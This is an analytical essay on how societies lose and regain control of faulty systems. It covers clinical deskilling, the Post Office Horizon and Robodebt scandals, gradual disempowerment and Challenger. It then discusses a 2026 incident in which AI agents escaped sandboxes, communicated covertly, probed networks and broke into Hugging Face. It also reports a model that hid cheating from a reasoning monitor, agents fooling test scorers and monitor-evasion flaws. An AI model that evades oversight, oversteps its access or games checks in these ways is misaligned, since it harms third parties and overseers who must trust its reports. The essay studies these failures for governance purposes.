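*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a further objection, that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is proportionally about the same as the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change, but the doctors found too few of them to rule out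 a large fall.

A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after stopping. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

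The trial is inconclusive because its margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 per cent. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case losing it would have had little effect on them.

Neither study could compare how the doctors performed with how they would have performed if they had never used AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines skill loss by that comparison and describes the evidence for it as still emerging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

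Two small studies also looked at people who were still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study in which Shen and Tamkin gave some of 52 novice software engineers access to an AI assistant. Those with access understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the assistant passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. The share of the reasoning they had done themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked for help. Both studies tested only short-term learning, and in the puzzle experiment weaker solvers may simply have asked for more help.

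If experienced doctors recover their old habits within weeks of switching the AI off, relying on it makes it only slightly harder to stop using it. A generation that never learned the work would be a much bigger problem, and the limited studies of learners give more reason to worry about that.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Two government scandals show how long a faulty system can last even when people have every technical means of stopping it. From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system run by the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most of the branches, and the Post Office made them repay any shortfall that Horizon showed.

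Some of these shortfalls existed only in Horizon's records. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen appeared to freeze. Each further key press recorded the delivery again, until Horizon showed £24,000 that the branch had never received.

The Post Office treated such figures as proof of theft or false accounting. Prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, charged more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise, and the defendants rarely had the data to do so. Some went to prison, and many others lost their homes or businesses. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) counts about 10,000 people eligible for redress and records that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a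 result of the scandal.

Subpostmasters had complained from the beginning, and the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, its main expert witness, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office kept insisting publicly that Horizon was reliable. It also falsely denied that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

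Correcting the convictions took two decades. A group of 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, took the Post Office to the High Court, where Mr Justice Fraser found in December 2019 that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. After a television drama about the case caused a public outcry in January 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

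The Post Office could have kept using Horizon for ordinary accounts but stopped treating its figures as proof. Nothing in the software prevented this change, which would have avoided most of the harm. But the subpostmasters bore that harm, while the Post Office would have had to admit that its evidence was unsound. Each conviction gave it more to admit, so stopping became harder for reasons unrelated to the software. The Post Office also depended on Horizon technically. In 2025, more than five years after the judgment, branches were still using a later version because the project to replace it had run late.

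### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, the government claimed to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the scheme would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 each fortnight and demand money back. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

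In its 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. At the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, two mothers told of sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without a change in the law. Officials went ahead without one, and the government included more than A$1 billion of expected savings in its budget. The commission found that officials later misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. From 2017, members of a tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department kept using the method and did not appeal. An appeal might have led to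 a binding ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department cancelled it, so the court had nothing to decide.

Deanna Amato brought the case that succeeded, with help from the same legal aid service. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and conceded days later that her debt had no legal basis. It announced refunds in 2020, and in 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

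Courts, inquiries and journalists restored control in both countries, though they could not give back lives or years lost to prison. They could restore control because they did not depend on the system at fault. For example, a judge could rule against the Post Office because the court did not rely on Horizon.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues consider a future in which no institution needs people very much, not even those that now correct the others. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because none of them could work without human labour and cooperation. As AI replaces that labour, this dependence on people disappears and their deliberate steering becomes weaker.

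Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the United States' national income. If AI did most of the work, households would have less to spend and workers could no longer press their demands by going on strike.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they cannot mistreat too many of these people without losing revenue or having orders refused. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives off AI profits to a rentier state, which lives off income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons would also replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order.

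The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, people have had to spread ideas themselves, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could outlast the communities they damaged.

All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that insists on having people make decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. The changes can also reinforce each other. For example, a company that has grown rich through automation can lobby against limits on automation. People might end up materially comfortable but with almost no say in what happens. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford food or land because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

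#### Ownership, law and voting

Even if people no longer worked, they could still own companies, receive profits and replace boards of directors. But their share of all capital might shrink, and their power with it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. An invented example shows how this might happen again. Suppose people control half of all capital and, because they spend much of their income, their capital grows by 3 per cent a year. Firms that no person effectively directs control the other half and reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 10 per cent a year. After 30 years, people have 2.4 times as much capital as they started with, but their share of the total has fallen from 50 to about 12 per cent.

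The weak point is the assumption that nobody directs those firms. If shareholders still direct them, the more pressing problem is that most people own few shares. Humans would keep power, but it would pass to a small group.

Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would make people's livelihoods depend on the state just when the state needed them least. Voters might still protect themselves, since a vote does not depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have political influence and secure pensions. Norway also remained democratic after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as protest loses its force and politicians rely on AI to draft laws too complex for voters to follow.

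Neither the pensioners nor Norway can settle the matter, because both belong to societies that still depend on human work. But the paper's answer shows only how voting might become less effective. People could use the vote they have now to limit automation or guarantee themselves a share of its profits before their bargaining power declines.

Institutions can also restrain each other, as the courts restrained the Post Office. The paper responds that institutions can also influence each other harmfully, citing tobacco companies, which used their money to shape both law and public attitudes.

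Perhaps the best reply is that AI itself could help. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could ask them to watch for any loss of human influence and to represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposed remedies, but they doubt that aligning each system is enough. A company's AI could faithfully serve the company while the economy as a whole met people's needs less and less. How well delegates worked would depend largely on whether ordinary people had delegates as capable as those of governments and large firms.

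"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes, but maintains that people can still intervene. The paper describes a mechanism but does not establish how likely it is. Its argument is hard to test because no society has ever managed without human labour. The loss of control would become permanent only if AI could replace people almost everywhere. As long as power stations and data centres need human repair crews, people keep some of the leverage that the paper says they will lose.

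### Does this route need an acute failure?

On Kulveit and colleagues' account it doesn't. Many small changes, each of them profitable or convenient, could be enough.

Stix and colleagues give sudden failures a larger role. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears. The catalyst could be an AI system pursuing the wrong aims or an ordinary malfunction. They expect society to reach this state unless it carefully manages the pressures to deploy AI, and they think a catalyst is very likely to appear eventually.

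We can judge a failure's role by asking what would have happened without it. Suppose the benefits agency's software breaks down for a week in year six, and the agency discovers that nobody can make the payments by hand. The breakdown reveals the agency's dependence but doesn't cause it. If instead a cyberattack bankrupts the last alternative supplier in year three, the cost of stopping might jump from about £85 million to £110 million. The agency would then reach the point at which stopping no longer seems worthwhile a year earlier than it would have without the attack.

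A breakdown in year two could even help if it frightened the agency into keeping some case workers and usable records. Horizon and Robodebt harmed people one branch or one letter at a time, and each victim could at first believe the mistake was their own. If Horizon had shown a false shortfall in every branch on the same morning, the Post Office could hardly have accused all its subpostmasters of theft.

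## How one failure changes the response to the next

A failure that prompts an institution to correct a fault can also leave it with fewer staff, less money and less public trust for dealing with the next failure. If repeated failures weaken people's ability to respond more than the lessons strengthen it, people could contain several failures and still face a later one that they can't contain.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

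In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea for AI. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions interact and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes an existential catastrophe in one abrupt event.

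Her causal pathway begins with many AI systems that each cause local trouble. The trouble spreads through groups of connected institutions, such as banks and markets, and disruptions from different groups make each other worse. As the damage builds, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to fade. Society may partially recover along the way.

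She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made people doubt genuine news, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals control huge numbers of insecure household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, a distrustful public riots, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

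In a decisive takeover, one system reaches almost every part of society, and each resource it gains helps it gain more. In the 2040 scenario, no system has that reach, and none needs to be superintelligent. Someone watching only for a takeover would see a series of ordinary social problems. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. The path she describes also needs a trigger, unlike gradual disempowerment.

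She answers two objections, one of which is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Tighter connections explain how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The pandemic is an awkward example because most economies recovered within a few years, partly because vaccines from a few countries reached many others.

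The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. This is a reasonable research programme, but until someone specifies the critical thresholds, almost any series of harmful events could count as accumulation.

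Her trigger also doesn't fit her claim that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, because an attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A better test of the hypothesis would be a shock that people used to absorb and no longer can.

### When shocks outrun repair

Suppose a national agency has 100 people trained to deal with cyberattacks and needs 60 of them to contain a typical attack. After each attack, 18 people resign or get tied up in the clean-up. The agency trains three replacements a month.

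If attacks come every four months, the agency replaces only 12 of the 18 people it loses in each attack, so it has six fewer people for the next one. It has 64 people for the seventh attack and 58 for the eighth. It can't contain the eighth, although that attack is no bigger than the first. If attacks come every eight months, the agency can train 24 people between attacks, more than it loses, so it is fully staffed for every attack.

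Kasirzadeh's pathway adds a complication, because damage also slows repair. Suppose the agency's own staff do the training, and every four who remain can train one replacement before the next attack. An agency that starts with x people then has

1.25 × (x − 18)

when the next attack comes, up to its limit of 100. The break-even point is 90. Above it the agency recovers, and below it the agency shrinks a little more each time.

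When the agency is at its full strength of 100 people, an ordinary attack leaves 82, who can bring the number back to 100. But if it loses 40 people in one large attack, the remaining 60 can rebuild only to 75. The agency then faces the next five ordinary attacks with 75, 71, 67, 61 and 53 people, and cannot withstand the fifth. If an ally had lent it 20 people immediately after the large attack, it would have returned to more than 90 and recovered fully, so the decline is lasting only if no such help exists.

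A contained failure can also weaken the response to later ones by changing what people believe or rely on, even if it uses up no staff or money.

### Near misses that look like successes

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers at NASA came to accept a dangerous fault in the space shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints were sealed by rubber rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, partly because a second ring sat behind the first. More shuttles came back with damaged rings, and each safe return seemed to confirm that judgment, so they came to accept greater damage.

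Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People mostly followed the rules and wrote down their reasons, which made the process hard to notice from inside. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. They couldn't prove that cold had caused the damage to booster seals on earlier flights, since it had also occurred on a warm day. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

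A presidential commission later compared every launch, including those without ring damage, which made the link to cold clear. It found damage on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or more, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or less.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of them NASA staff, read about a manager who skipped safety checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a fault appeared, but the craft survived because it happened to be at a favorable angle to the sun. In a third, the angle was unfavorable and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager who got lucky about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and well above the one whose mission failed, although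 all three had made the same decisions.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same estimate of the danger. The choices were hypothetical, but they fit what Vaughan found in NASA's records.

Near misses don't always reassure people. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people prepared less after a storm that had simply spared them, but more if the description made clear how close the damage had come. How an organisation describes a near miss may therefore matter as much as whether it records one.

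There was a similar near miss before the Hugging Face attack. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same weakness in their sandbox and given up. The sandbox held because those models stopped trying, but anyone who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that it worked. The model behind most of the attack was much more persistent.

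### Repairs that leave the fault behind

OpenAI repaired its package store in early July 2026 but did not change the agents' behaviour, so they soon had a new message board. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe files and networks outside the task had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Training had then reinforced the probing. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of other exercises in which agents were meant to work together.

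Sometimes a repair hides a failure without fixing it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. After enough of this training, the model largely stopped mentioning cheating but still cheated. Someone who counted only how often its reasoning was flagged would have thought the problem nearly solved.

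### Handing the defence to machines

AI agents can act day and night and in large numbers, so defenders may conclude that people are too slow to stop them and may give automated systems more authority. Hugging Face's detection of the attack relied substantially on its own AI-based defences, which might seem to be an example of this. Those defences clearly helped, and IST suggests that a similar intrusion could have done more damage at an organisation with weaker ones.

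But Hugging Face already had its AI monitoring before the attack, so the attack can't explain why the company relied on AI. Detecting an intruder also takes less authority than deciding what to shut down. The case shows that defenders already depend on AI, but it is only weak evidence that failures make them depend on it more.

OpenAI's plans since the attack are a better example. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. OpenAI has expanded a system in which detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

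People still make the final decision. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which is a sensible default when the case is in doubt.

OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so staff should reach a decision within about an hour. The July agents took up to 13 hours to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, so staff who received and understood an alert could probably have stopped them. The attack therefore supports helping people understand warnings more than it supports removing people from the decision, though faster attacks could change that. More automation would make matters worse if staff lost the skill to check its alarms, or if the monitor missed the same problems as the models it monitored.

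### Failures that led to lasting improvement

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania followed a near miss from which almost nobody learned. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time, and the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor urged their employer to warn other operators, but the company did not do so. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators there made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted, though very little radiation escaped.

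This time the industry changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required better training, redesigned control rooms, and emergency instructions that operators could follow without first knowing what had gone wrong. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and tells all of them about each other's failures. By the NRC's count, significant events fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. The reforms don't explain the whole decline, since operators were also gaining experience and companies earn more money from reliable reactors.

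The industry created the institute, but it didn't rely on goodwill alone, because the NRC could close a plant and the companies' mutual insurer required membership. Standards could still slip. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had let the plant postpone the inspection that would have found the damage sooner.

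Aviation gained a way to learn from near misses after one airline's warning failed to reach another. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

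The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976, lets pilots and controllers report mistakes confidentially. NASA runs it because pilots were unlikely to confess to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, estimates that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent in the decade after 1998. It's hard to separate the reporting system's contribution from that of better aircraft and equipment, such as the ground-proximity alarms that the regulator also required after the TWA crash.

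Collecting reports doesn't help unless somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found, in data that existed before the collision, more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, 85 of them extremely close.

AI has nothing comparable so far. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Companies, regulators and databases don't agree on whether to count an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but didn't.

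### The "warning shot" argument

OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The phrase reflects a hope that a limited, public failure will persuade people to prepare for a worse one. Three Mile Island is a good precedent because it changed the nuclear industry while harming few people, if any.

People disagree about what the attack was a warning of. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", have revised some of their views, according to the Indian Express. They concede that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak ones. But they don't think people are losing control of AI, because the agents were still pursuing their assigned tasks and people could intervene. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, objects to words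 such as "scheming" and "rogue" because he thinks they assume intentions that the behaviour may not establish.

The remedy depends on whether the failure is attributed to weak containment, which calls for better security, or to badly specified goals, which call for better training. The sceptics think the case for slowing AI development would become much stronger only if agents began to defeat serious attempts to control them. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, adds that talk of catastrophe can postpone regulation by focusing attention on the future. She argues that companies avoid responsibility by calling their systems autonomous when the harm is spectacular and mere tools when it is mundane.

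The sceptics seem right that the July attack was not the beginning of a takeover, but it can still serve as a warning. Poor isolation and late detection are worth correcting whether or not the sceptics are right. It is harder to say whether companies will keep up the effort once they are less alarmed.

### What companies and governments did

#### Pauses

In August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that Anthropic had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of the training of models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Tests had also suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so the pause can't be attributed to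 the attack alone.

The August work left at least one fault in place. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, which it hadn't done in July. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through flaws nobody had known about, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the changes, which include training environments without internet access.

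A pause that ends isn't a failure if it lasts long enough for the repairs. Searching for unknown flaws is an advance on fixing known ones, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the repairs are good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review, had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

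OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The company can reverse that decision at any time. Withholding a model from the public also does little to reduce the danger inside the company, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack.

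No law required any of these pauses, and Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause a few months earlier. Its safety policy had committed it to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change came before the incidents, so they can't have caused it, but it shows how easily a company can drop a commitment that competition has made harder to keep. Anthropic did pause some work in the summer without the promise, but a pause of a few weeks gives rivals much less time to catch up than a long halt would.

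#### Disclosure

In September OpenAI announced a system for disclosing incidents and described six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI was much more open than in May, when warnings didn't even reach the right people inside the company. But it still chooses what to publish and how, and IST found that the organisations that reported incidents over the summer varied a good deal in how much detail they gave. Most governments don't have a reporting system that could make up for these gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

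#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this access. Testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest because it is now one of the evaluators, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

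Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

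OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is a useful protection.

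Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, though OpenAI disputes this.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. Nobody can judge how much weight a company gives the findings until an evaluator reports something the company would rather not hear.

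#### The accord and the law

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presents its November agreements as partly fulfilling that promise.

The binding rules on reporting incidents predate the July attack and might not have covered it. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four parts to the definition. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, none of which the attack caused. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether agents trying to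 fool a test's scorer fit that description. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition.

| Response | Voluntary? | Carried out? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pauses | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Yes, by its own account | 11 days |
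| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Reportedly | Unclear; OpenAI can reverse it |
| OpenAI's disclosure system | Yes | Begun | Too early to say |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Yes | Begun in October | Too early to say |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Yes | In part, from November | Apollo's pilot is due to run four months |
| White House accord | Yes | In part | Too early to say |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | SB 53 is in force; RAISE from January 2027 | Both passed before the attack |

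By December 2026, the companies had done a lot, but only the older laws required any of it. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, a regulator and an insurer could punish a nuclear company that lost interest.

### Signs that learning is outpacing erosion

The time between the first sign of trouble and when somebody stops it would be a better measure of whether people are learning than the number of reported incidents, which rises both when agents misbehave more and when companies look harder. At OpenAI, eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and an effective response. If the company's new alerts work, that gap should shrink to hours. If people are learning, old causes should also stop recurring. Most of the incidents that Bouke examined involved internet access from a supposedly isolated environment, and another year of the same pattern would suggest that fixes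 were not spreading between companies.

Hidden faults are harder to count, but two teams that search separately can estimate how many there are, much as biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60, of which the teams have found 30 and missed 30. If 12 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 25 in total, with two still hidden. The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same difficult flaws, so they should use different methods and ideally different AI models.

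Other evidence will take longer to arrive. It would be encouraging if OpenAI were still spending as much on monitoring two years after the attack, even though a competitor had stopped. It would also help if a drill showed that staff could investigate an alarm and shut down a training run with the AI monitors switched off.

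## What keeps large failures reversible

People are most likely to reverse a large failure if they notice it early, have enough time to act, and know who has the authority to stop the system. They also need safeguards, fallbacks and ways to rebuild that the failure hasn't affected. Having most of these is often not enough. For example, spotting a fault within seconds does little good if nobody on duty is allowed to switch the system off.

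### Early detection

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of one of its programs for about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, explains how this happened.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It ran on eight servers. Knight had just updated it, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders with that setting started it again. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old code once an order was filled, so the server kept trading for orders it had already filled and turned 212 customer orders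 into four million trades.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the program and mentioned the old code. The market didn't open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it did any damage. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool had no automatic alarms, did not display the limits that staff were supposed to watch, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

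Detection times for AI agents in 2026 varied widely. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on 28 July and within an hour ended the runs and isolated the machines. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In one, an agent invented identities to win approval for malicious code in a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

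Other failures took months to discover or confirm. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that a made-up tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's May break-in.

In December, Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that AI companies had quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what models can do. The long delays in detection support her concern, since nobody can contain an escape they haven't noticed. They are weaker evidence that the gap is widening, because showing that would require comparing detection times for similar incidents over several years.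 A long delay can also partly reflect a better search, since a company that searches its old records thoroughly will find old incidents.

#### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It proposes watching for seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. A scale from 0 to 5 summarises the evidence. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of these behaviours, and at Level 1 they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent ones. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

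The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. The agents were in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they harmed a real company and looked for ways to hide what they had done, which suggests Level 4. The scale depends partly on where a system was running, which in July was a poor guide to where it could do damage. A common scale would still be useful, because government officials and AI companies often mean different things by a "serious warning". In two tabletop exercises on a loss-of-control incident, the institute found a large gap between the two groups' understanding.

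### Enough time

How quickly people must notice a failure depends on how fast it grows. Suppose a failure begins on N machines and the number doubles every d hours. After t hours it has reached N × 2^(t/d) machines. If C is the largest number that responders can contain, they have until N × 2^(t/d) = C. Solving for t gives

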